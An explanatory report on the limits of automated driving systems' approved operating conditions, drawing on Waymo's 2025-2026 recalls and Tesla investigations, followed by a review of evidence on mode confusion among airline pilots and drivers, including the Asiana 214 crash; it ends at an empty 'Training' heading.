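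## Can a driving system's approved conditions be specified well enough before it is deployed?

Before landing in fog, a flight crew can check a short list of conditions covering winds, lights and radio beams. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) similarly sets out the conditions it is approved for, but roads are much less orderly than runways. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has an unusually full public record of how well an ODD works in practice. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed five recalls, mostly because its cars had driven incorrectly on roads where the company allowed them to drive.

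### What the domain contains

The usual definition of the operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. Its conditions can include places, weather, times of day, and the presence or absence of particular road or traffic features.

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies a vocabulary for writing these conditions down. It sorts them into three groups:

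- *Scenery* covers road types, lanes, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and also temporary structures such as road works.
- *Environmental conditions* cover weather, light, airborne dust or smoke, and the car's data connection.
- *Dynamic elements* cover other traffic, including emergency vehicles, and the car's own speed.

An author can attach numbers to many of these conditions, such as millimetres of rain per hour. The standard does not specify which numbers are safe for a particular car. The manufacturer chooses them, and a regulator may tighten them.

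A manufacturer can list the conditions it allows and bar all others, or list only the conditions it bars. The first method is more cautious about conditions that nobody thought of, but it does not exclude them all. Suppose a company allows its cars only on freeways, in daylight and in dry weather. A freeway with cones across two of its lanes on a sunny afternoon still meets every condition on the list, even if nobody considered cones when writing it.

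California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to describe their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they are designed to drive in, and to certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The permit can then restate those limits. In 2023 the DMV let Mercedes-Benz offer its Drive Pilot system on certain highways, in daylight and at no more than 40 mph. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads.

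For many cars on sale to the public, the driving system's limits appear only as warnings in the owner's manual, which a driver may never read. After a fatal crash in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that carmakers build in safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Without such safeguards, the driver has to remember the limits and apply them.

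### At the edge of the domain

J3016 sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5, and the level determines who must act when the car reaches the limits of its operational design domain (ODD).

| Level | Example | Who watches the road | What should happen at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | the driver, always | the driver takes over, with or without a warning |
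| 3 | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | the system, inside its ODD | the system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving until they do |
| 4 | Waymo's robotaxis | the system, inside its ODD | the system brings the car to a safe stop without help |

A driving system at Level 3 or above must allow people to switch it on only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. Level 2 systems have no such requirement, because the driver is supposed to supervise all of the driving.

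A Level 3 car must give its driver time to take over. Under the UN's regulation on automated lane keeping, a system that asks the driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. In that time a car covers about 590 feet at 40 mph, and about 1,180 feet at 81 mph, the highest speed the regulation allows. The system must therefore detect the edge of its approved conditions from that far away or cope for ten seconds with whatever lies beyond it. Heavy rain can be forecast well in advance, but a car gets very little notice of cones just over the crest of a hill.

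A robotaxi has no driver to take over. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff, but the staff do not steer, so the car must bring itself to what J3016 calls a *minimal risk condition*. This is usually a stop somewhere reasonably safe, though stopping on a freeway may be dangerous.

A car can also fail without leaving its domain, by driving badly when every written condition holds. Getting better at detecting the domain's limits does not prevent such failures. The company has to improve the driving or narrow the domain to exclude the situation, and Waymo has done both.

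### School buses

In the United States, a recall of a driverless car is often a software update that the company sends to its own fleet. The vehicle counts below therefore show how many cars had the software in question, not how many malfunctioned.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | new software |
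| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | a narrower domain |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | drove into freeway construction zones | no freeways, then new software |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes | no freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | did not reliably follow hand signals at junctions | new software |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus that still had its stop arm out.

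The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Georgia. Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. The district also reported five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo declined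 to suspend service and said it believed its cars now handled stopped buses better than human drivers did.

Incidents continued after the recall. The NTSB is investigating several in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*), NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

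That majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty software was in use for less than three months before the fix, while the period after the fix was almost a year. The later period could therefore contain more incidents even if the rate had fallen considerably. Still, a complete fix should have left very few. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, so violations may have continued.

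Wilson also describes a case in which consulting a person did not help, because a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus and the car then broke the law.

The school-bus failures happened inside the domain, on streets and in weather and hours that Waymo had approved, because a software update had changed how the cars behaved in those conditions. The district's proposal would have narrowed the domain to exclude the conditions where the fault appeared. Waymo would have lost several hours of service on school days, but the limit would have been easy to enforce because it depended only on time and location. Such a limit is a sensible temporary measure while a company finds out whether its fix works.

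### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that the car might be unable to cross, and the car drove on at a lower speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded the same day by changing the "approved scope of operation" for the whole fleet.

Waymo used weather controls and changes to its cars' maps to bar them from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Barring only flooded roads would not have worked while the cars could not be relied on to stop at one. The company can judge the risk of flooding from a forecast, so the restriction does not depend on a car recognizing a flood on the spot. However, Waymo gives up many trips on roads that turn out to be dry, and a car can still encounter a flood in an unexpected place.

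Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall. NHTSA acknowledged the interim one and required an amended report describing the final fix.

### Freeways with closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first known cases of its cars entering closed freeway sections came the following spring. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix. The cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

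The company says this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so a car might enter a closed lane to keep clear of them.

Waymo described the remedy in an amended report of 2 July. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff help more when a car entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June.

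Accounts differ on when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo's report gives 25 June as the start. On 29 July, Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, described the return as under way. A day later, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars on Bay Area freeways within days. The dates are compatible if Waymo restarted in stages, since its report does not specify which cities or what kind of trips resumed in June.

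The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. At about the same time, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic.

Reports give different dates for the two incidents that mattered most to California. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November and that the Interstate 280 incident happened the next day. But the recall documents list three incidents on 9 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the Route 101 incident in the previous week, so the later date is more likely.

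The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, effective 11 November. It restricted both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

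The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else as well. It had offered them in five of its operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counts 13 operating areas in total, while Potter counts 15. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

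Waymo filed the two further recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes. Its cars were still off freeways on 30 November. Before they can return to freeways in California, Waymo must show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no date for their return.

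The June fix did not solve the problem, but we can't tell from the incident counts alone whether it helped. There were 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November, while the fleet grew. A fair comparison needs the number of freeway miles driven in each period, and ideally the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

### Would a more exact domain have helped?

Waymo could have excluded construction zones in writing, as the Mercedes-Benz permit does. ISO 34503 provides terms for specifying them. Such an exclusion is useful with a person in the driver's seat, who can see the cones, but without one it works only if the software recognises the zone or the company knows about it beforehand.

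How much Waymo can know in advance depends on the closure. Road authorities schedule many closures days ahead, so Waymo could have added the Phoenix closures to its maps if the schedules were accurate. A crew that closes a lane after a crash gives no notice, so the car has to recognise the cones. When police officers slow traffic by driving across all the lanes, the obstruction moves, lasts a few minutes and may involve no cones.

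This explains why companies tend to draw domains by road type. A map shows reliably whether a road is a freeway, and a car can obey that boundary without recognising anything. "Freeways without closed lanes" is closer to what Waymo needed, but to enforce it the car would have to recognise closed lanes, which is what it had failed to do. In Greenwood and colleagues' terms, freeways with and without closed lanes formed a single category for anyone who had only the map. Waymo therefore had to hand over all of that category or none of it, and in November it chose none.

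The two causes that Waymo reported also call for different repairs. If the software does not recognise a construction zone, no written limit can keep the car out, however exact it is. A firm rule against entering could help when the software recognises the zone but gives priority to avoiding another hazard, although the rule might sometimes force the car to brake hard in front of a truck. Waymo's June update addressed both causes, and its recall report does not break down the incidents by cause.

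The approved domain still seems to have had some value, because the limits that Waymo could check from a map or a clock seem to have held. None of the five recalls involved a car driving in a city or on a type of road that the company had excluded. The failures came from temporary things, such as a bus with its lights flashing, standing water, a row of cones or an officer's raised hand.

### Safer on average

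Waymo calculates that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. It divides its crashes by the miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel, and compares the result with an estimate for people driving in the same areas. The human estimate needs an adjustment because people do not report every minor crash. The comparison is more reliable for severe crashes, which the police usually learn about.

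Outside assessments have had similar results, though few are fully independent. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. An insurer has good reason to measure risk correctly, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and the injury figure was based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

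Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

Neither the Swiss Re study nor a 56.7-million-mile comparison that Waymo's researchers published in 2025 provides evidence about freeways. Both came before Waymo's public freeway service, and the comparison was limited to ordinary streets.

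Even an accurate average crash rate can hide conditions in which people should be driving instead of the AI. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road. A robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles, including 1 million past closed freeway lanes. It has 3 injury crashes per million miles near closed lanes and 0.15 per million elsewhere. Overall, the fleet has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than people, but near closed lanes it has three times as many.

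| Where the robotaxis drive (people drive the rest) | Injury crashes in 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 100 |
| everywhere | 17.9 |
| everywhere except near closed lanes | 15.9 |
| everywhere except freeways | 32 |

On these invented figures, the best domain excludes only the closed lanes. If nobody can enforce that boundary, barring the robotaxis from all freeways causes 14 more injury crashes than letting them drive everywhere, because people then drive 19 million miles that the robotaxis would have driven more safely. Restricting the robotaxis too much can therefore do more harm than the original mistake.

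That is the best argument against California's order, but it rests on two unproven assumptions: that Waymo's advantage on ordinary streets carries over to open freeways, and that its passengers would otherwise travel by freeway in cars with human drivers. The calculation also gives all injuries equal weight, even though passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, while road workers rely on every driver to stay out of the work zone and gain nothing from the fleet's good average elsewhere. The cars had kept entering work zones after one round of repairs, so the DMV had reasonable grounds to stop them until Waymo could produce better evidence.

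Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they do not appear in its crash rates. Crash counts would also have been slow to show whether the cars were as safe as human drivers near closed lanes. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles there, a fleet would need to drive about three million miles there without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. Counting how often cars enter closed lanes reveals the problem much sooner, and these counts led to the recalls.

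### Cameras in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras and leaves the driver responsible throughout. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor and respond properly.

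In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, after which it can seek a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. Its investigators had found that, in the crashes they reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash.

Waymo's software detected the floodwater in April, but the car responded badly. In the Tesla crashes, the system did not detect that it had reached its limits. A driver who has come to expect warnings may take the absence of one to mean that visibility is good enough for the system, though Tesla can fairly point out that the driver has to watch the road anyway and that fog is as visible to a person as to a camera. At 65 mph, a warning two seconds before a collision leaves the driver about 190 feet in which to look up, understand the problem and brake.

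A more exact limit in the manual would not solve this, because a Tesla has to estimate visibility with the same cameras that the fog or glare is impairing. Even if Tesla barred the system whenever visibility fell below 500 feet, a car whose software classified a washed-out image as an empty road would keep driving. Airports, by contrast, measure runway visual range with instruments beside the runway, so a crew does not have to judge the fog through the windscreen before starting an approach.

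## How often do people misread which mode is active?

Airline pilots who answer surveys recall being confused or surprised by their automation two or three times a year on average, usually without serious consequences. Drivers' confusion is harder to count because most of the evidence comes from short road tests, simulators and questionnaires, which are better at showing how confusion arises than how often.

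### When two diagrams disagree

An engineer can draw any machine with modes as a *state diagram*, with a box for each mode and an arrow for each event that switches the machine between modes. A user has a rougher diagram in mind, and mode confusion is a mismatch between the two. The user may be wrong about which mode the machine is in, or may know the mode but misunderstand what the machine does in it and which events switch the machine out of it.

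*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a remote control that works a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. Someone presses "VCR", starts a film, and presses "mute" when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because "mute" works only in the television mode. The remote has no display and its buttons spring back, so the user has to remember which of the four mode buttons they pressed last.

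Degani had a more dangerous experience with his car's cruise control on a rainy night. He set it at 40 mph in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control.

| What the driver did | What the cruise control did | What the driver had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| set the speed at 40 mph | held 40 mph | cruise control is holding 40 mph |
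| pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph | waited, with 40 mph still set | at first an override, later ordinary driving |
| lifted his foot on the exit ramp | went on waiting as the car slowed | the car will coast down to a low speed |
| let the car slow to just under 40 mph | took over and applied power | the car will keep slowing |

He lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which was empty at that hour.

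When the driver of this car takes their foot off the accelerator with the cruise control on, the car slows to the set speed if there is one and otherwise keeps slowing. The switches are in the same position in both cases, and no light shows whether a speed is set. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't tell which will happen without remembering a button they pressed ten miles earlier.

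### Finding the traps before use

Designers can search for this kind of trap without knowing anything about the driver. They look for two states that appear the same to the driver, apply the same action to both, and see whether the results differ. Andre and Degani did this by hand for the cruise control, which has only five states.

To check larger machines, designers need a program called a *model checker*. They supply two diagrams, one of the machine and one of what a user probably believes about it. The program starts both in the same state, applies every possible event, and records each new pair of states until no new pairs appear. A machine with five states and a user's diagram with four give at most 20 pairs. Two diagrams with a thousand states each give up to a million, which a computer can still search. Whenever the diagrams don't match, the program prints the steps that led there.

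In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby demonstrated the method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. As the aircraft nears the altitude its crew has chosen, the autopilot switches to a mode that levels it off. A pilot who adjusts the climb at that moment cancels the levelling-off, and the aircraft climbs past the chosen altitude. Crews had already made this mistake in a simulator. Rushby found the same sequence by running a model checker on the two diagrams alone.

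That example tested whether the method could find a known trap. A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied similar methods to a simplified design for a regional jet's flight guidance. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that even a partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot commands that the system ignored, and unintended side effects. The designers could have corrected all of these on paper.

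A model checker's results are only as good as the diagram it uses. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, looked for a way to assess mode confusion before regulators approve a car. They drew a diagram for a BMW 740d from its owner's manual, which led them to expect that the car would switch by itself from a hands-on mode to a hands-off one when conditions allowed. On the road, the dashboard only showed the hands-off mode as "ready", and the car switched when the driver let go of the wheel. A model checker using their first diagram would have analysed the wrong behaviour. Specialists had studied the manual closely and still got this wrong, so an ordinary buyer is unlikely to do better.

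Formal checking also cannot show how often people will fall into a trap, because it treats a sequence that happens once in a pilot's career the same as one that happens every week.

### What pilots report

The widely quoted figure of two mode confusion events per pilot per year comes from *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022). Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an aviation news digest, credits the figure to Joris Field, but the 145 pilots and the average it reports match the Brazilian survey. The pilots were invited through an airline crew association and messaging groups, and those who volunteered answered an online questionnaire in June 2021. Of the respondents, 81 per cent flew the Boeing 737.

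A third of the pilots reported no mode confusion in their last year of flying, and about half reported one to three cases. The questionnaire offered ranges instead of exact numbers, so the published average of 2.01 was calculated by using the middle of each range and counting the one answer of "more than 20" as 20. The pilot who gave that answer had also described such confusion as rare. Without that answer, the average is 1.9. The ranges are consistent with averages from about 1.3 to 2.7, so "about two" is a reasonable estimate, but two decimal places are too precise.

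In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found an average of about three automation surprises a year. This category is broader than misread modes because it includes any unexpected behaviour by the automation, so a somewhat higher figure makes sense. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state.

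If a pilot makes 300 flights a year, two events a year amount to one flight in 150, and an airline with a thousand such pilots would have more than five cases a day. Most cases do no harm. In Brazil, 81 pilots said the confusion had not affected the flight, while 40 had to correct their climb or descent and 12 had an unstable approach or had to abandon the landing.

Surveys miss any confusion that nobody recognised. In the Brazilian survey, pilots had noticed the problem themselves in 81 per cent of cases, and a colleague had pointed it out in another 17 per cent. Missing the unrecognised cases would lower the reported average, but pilots who had experienced mode confusion may have been more willing to answer, which would raise it.

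Pilots named three modes that control the vertical path as confusing far more often than any others, partly because these modes can change without a command. On the 737, if an unexpected wind pushes a descending aircraft more than 150 feet from its planned path, the system may stop following the path and start controlling speed instead. A pilot who does not know this rule sees the aircraft leave a path it had just been following correctly.

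Even professionals know some of these rules better than others. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 per cent for one case to 86 per cent for another. An average score for "understanding the autopilot" would hide this difference.

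In 2013, the FAA published a large review of flight-path automation by a government and industry working group. The review concluded that mode confusion errors continued to occur, as Albano and colleagues report. According to Avi-Go, it found automation surprise to be a factor in 23 per cent of the accidents and 45 per cent of the incidents it examined. These percentages deserve some caution because Avi-Go made a mistake about the pilot survey. They also describe only flights that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often pilots are confused on flights that end normally, as most do.

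### What pilots fail to notice

Simulators can reveal confusion that pilots might not report. In 1994 the human-factors researchers Sarter and Woods published an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated flight. It included situations that earlier surveys, incident reports and training had shown to cause trouble. The pilots could make the flight management system work in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding could affect them in unusual situations with little time to think.

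Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens later tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots as each flew a one-hour scenario. The pilots looked at speed, altitude and other basic readings far more than at the display of active modes. They often failed to check modes they had just selected or to notice modes that had changed automatically.

The best-known figure is that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes on the display, but its source is poorly documented. Rosenkrans quotes it from a 2004 conference paper by Boorman and Mumaw of Boeing, who attribute it only to "Boeing research". That may include the eye-tracking study Mumaw worked on. The display briefly marks these changes with a green box, so the pilots were missing a signal meant to attract attention.

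Pilots who miss the green box can still know which mode is active, because they also learn it from the movement of the thrust levers, the angle of the nose and the other instruments. A pilot who selects a climb and feels the aircraft climb may not need to read the label. Probably well below 30 per cent of mode changes, therefore, leave a pilot with a false belief about the mode.

Those other signs help less when the mode changes without a command, because the pilot has no reason to look for them. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers caused unexpected changes in the vertical mode, which the display showed normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. The researchers designed the situation to be difficult, so the result shows that pilots can stray after such a change, but not how often they do.

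Pilots do misread the active mode on real flights. In a 2007 report to NASA's confidential safety system, a Boeing 737 captain described flying through another aircraft's wake during a turn. The wake changed the mode that had been steering the aircraft to its assigned heading, and neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

### Asiana flight 214

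On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. In its 2014 report, the NTSB reconstructed the crew's mode error from the flight recorders and interviews. The weather was clear, and the crew were making a visual approach because the radio beam for the descent path was out of service. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777, and the captain supervising him was new to instructing.

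1. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path.
2. To descend faster, the pilot selected *flight level change*, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was lower than that, so the autopilot began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.
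4. The supervising captain switched off one of the two flight directors, which show pilots where to steer. Had both been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed.
5. At 500 feet, the speed had fallen to the intended 137 knots. The engines were still at idle, and the speed kept falling.
6. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. The speed dropped to 103 knots shortly before the impact.

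Three of the 307 people on board died. Like the remote's "mute" button, the flight level change button had two possible effects. It could start a climb or a descent, depending on a number set earlier for another purpose. The pilot recognised that problem at once, but his correction caused a second mode change that he did not recognise. He expected the autothrottle to protect the aircraft's speed. The 777's autothrottle usually did so, even switching itself on if the speed fell too far, but it did not do this in HOLD.

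Besides the mode error, the NTSB blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to monitor the speed and abandoning the landing too late. A glance at the airspeed would have revealed the danger whatever mode the pilots believed was active. But the NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system's complexities inadequately, which made the mode error more likely. An FAA test pilot had raised the same autothrottle behaviour during certification of the Boeing 787, so the problem was known before the crash and had been found without a model checker.

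### What drivers do on the road

Pilots train for every aircraft type they fly, but a driver may get a car with several modes and only a few minutes' explanation from a dealer. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) tried to reproduce that situation on a public highway in Gothenburg. Sixteen drivers each spent about 45 minutes in a Volvo with manual driving, a Level 2 mode that required hands on the wheel and constant supervision, and a Level 3 mode that required neither. A person hidden in the back seat simulated the Level 3 mode by driving the car.

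| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| switched off Level 2 without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 (the paper gives both) |
| took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| did not know the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

The last row is the clearest evidence of mode confusion. The car returned control about eight times per drive, or about 128 times across all 16 drivers. Three drivers were confused the first time it happened to them, and the researchers saw no confusion at later handovers. Two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, the mode they had been using before, but it switched to manual. The drivers may have learned quickly, but the count misses any who were confused and did not mention it.

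Van der Ploeg and colleagues saw a different problem in their BMW, which has a Level 3 mode for slow motorway traffic. One driver knew which mode was ending but was wrong about how to leave it. A few seconds after he switched the mode on, the traffic ahead sped up and the car prompted him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not speed up. In that mode, the accelerator works only when the driver is gripping the steering wheel, and he was just touching it.

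The car's behaviour was consistent with the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, so a manufacturer cannot simply remove the condition. The team suggested an audible instruction to grip the wheel when a driver presses only the accelerator. Other drivers in the tests took over without trouble when they had no urgent need to speed up or brake. These were pilot tests of one car, so they show that drivers can make this mistake but not how often they do.

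The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of Level 2 systems, 30 of them in real traffic or on test tracks. Several found that drivers did not know which mode was active or what it required of them:

- In a study comparing Level 2 with a much more automated mode, only 10 per cent of participants correctly understood both modes and who was responsible in each.
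- In a survey of Tesla owners and non-owners, about 20 per cent wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands away while Autopilot was active.
- In a survey of 838 Volvo drivers, many could not easily distinguish the symbol for a system that was available from the symbol for one that was active but not intervening at that moment.

The Tesla and Volvo results show what people know when asked, but a driver who answers wrongly may never act on the mistake. A road study of the Tesla Model S by Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020) provides more direct evidence. They recorded several times when drivers thought the car was steering itself but it was controlling only its speed or nothing at all. Drivers often found out from the car's unexpected movement or from the researchers rather than from the display.

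Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes related work at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their own awareness of the situation higher, but they travelled further before reacting to both foreseeable and sudden hazards. The university's summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the difference. The experiment measured awareness of the road rather than of the active mode, and a driver can miss a pedestrian while knowing which mode is active.

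### Does behaviour show what a driver believes?

Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so many infer it from behaviour. If a driver texts in a mode that requires full attention, these researchers record mode confusion. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that this inference is unreliable in both directions. The driver may know that the car needs supervision and answer the message anyway. Another driver may be wrong about the mode but keep their hands on the wheel out of habit, by chance or because the car prompts them to.

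The size of the error depends on how common each case is. Suppose 10 of 100 drivers using a hands-on mode believe it is hands-off. Suppose also that six of those 10 let go of the wheel, as do 18 of the 90 who know which mode is active.

| | Hands off | Hands on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the mode | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Right about the mode | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A researcher who assumed that every driver who let go of the wheel was confused would report 24 confused drivers. The true number is 10, made up of six who let go and four who seemed to be doing everything correctly. A clearer display might help the six confused drivers who let go, but it would do little for the other 18, who already knew the rule.

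This weakens several of the results above. In Kim and colleagues' study, the drivers who took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 may have been testing the car, and in two of the 11 cases their hands hovered beside the wheel. Those who kept their hands on in Level 3 may have distrusted the car. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these explanations. They also use "mode confusion" to include drivers who know the mode but do not behave accordingly, so their totals are not comparable with a count of false beliefs.

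Cases are much stronger when different kinds of evidence agree. One driver in the 2020 Tesla study noticed that he was having to steer, realised the car was not doing it, and then saw that the Autopilot symbol was missing from the dashboard. His expectation, his actions and the state of the car are all on record. The Asiana crash is also strong, since the recorders show the mode, the pilot described his expectation afterwards, and no pilot would knowingly leave the engines at idle while the speed fell below the target.

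The pilot surveys rely on pilots noticing and remembering their own mistakes, rather than on an outsider's reading of their behaviour. They are good evidence that mode confusion happens regularly in airline flying, but weaker evidence of exactly how often.

Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures, but some may mislead. In the Macquarie experiment, drivers rated their own awareness higher as their reactions got worse, so answers to "How aware were you?" may be misleading. A question with a checkable answer, such as "Who is steering now?", would be more useful, although asking it during a drive may remind the driver to look.

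### Which remedies work?

#### Displays

Making the active mode more visible has had mixed results. In the Gothenburg study, drivers in Level 2 took their hands off the wheel four times with a display that had a large picture of hands on the wheel, and seven times with one that had a small symbol. These numbers are tiny, and the researchers had not set out to compare the displays. A separate 2025 study by Kim and other colleagues found that a permanent symbol or text improved drivers' understanding that they had to hold the wheel. In their review of earlier work, the Macquarie researchers also favour continuous, easily understood information about the system's status and limits.

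Adding sound does not guarantee that drivers will notice which mode is active. In the 2020 Tesla study, drivers failed to notice that they had switched off the automation even though the car gave both a sound and a visual signal. A study in the Department for Transport's review found that spoken messages did not improve drivers' awareness of the situation. In another, 22 participants trusted a combination of detailed sound and visual information most, but trust is a poor measure of success when some drivers already trust the system too much.

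Vibration cues have worked better in aviation. In a 1999 simulator experiment, Sklar and Sarter signalled unexpected mode changes with a visual cue, a vibration on the body, or both. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster when they felt a vibration. This held even when they were busy with other visual tasks, which is when they are most likely to miss a visual cue such as a green box. A vibration can alert pilots to a change, but they still have to know what the new mode does.

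#### Training

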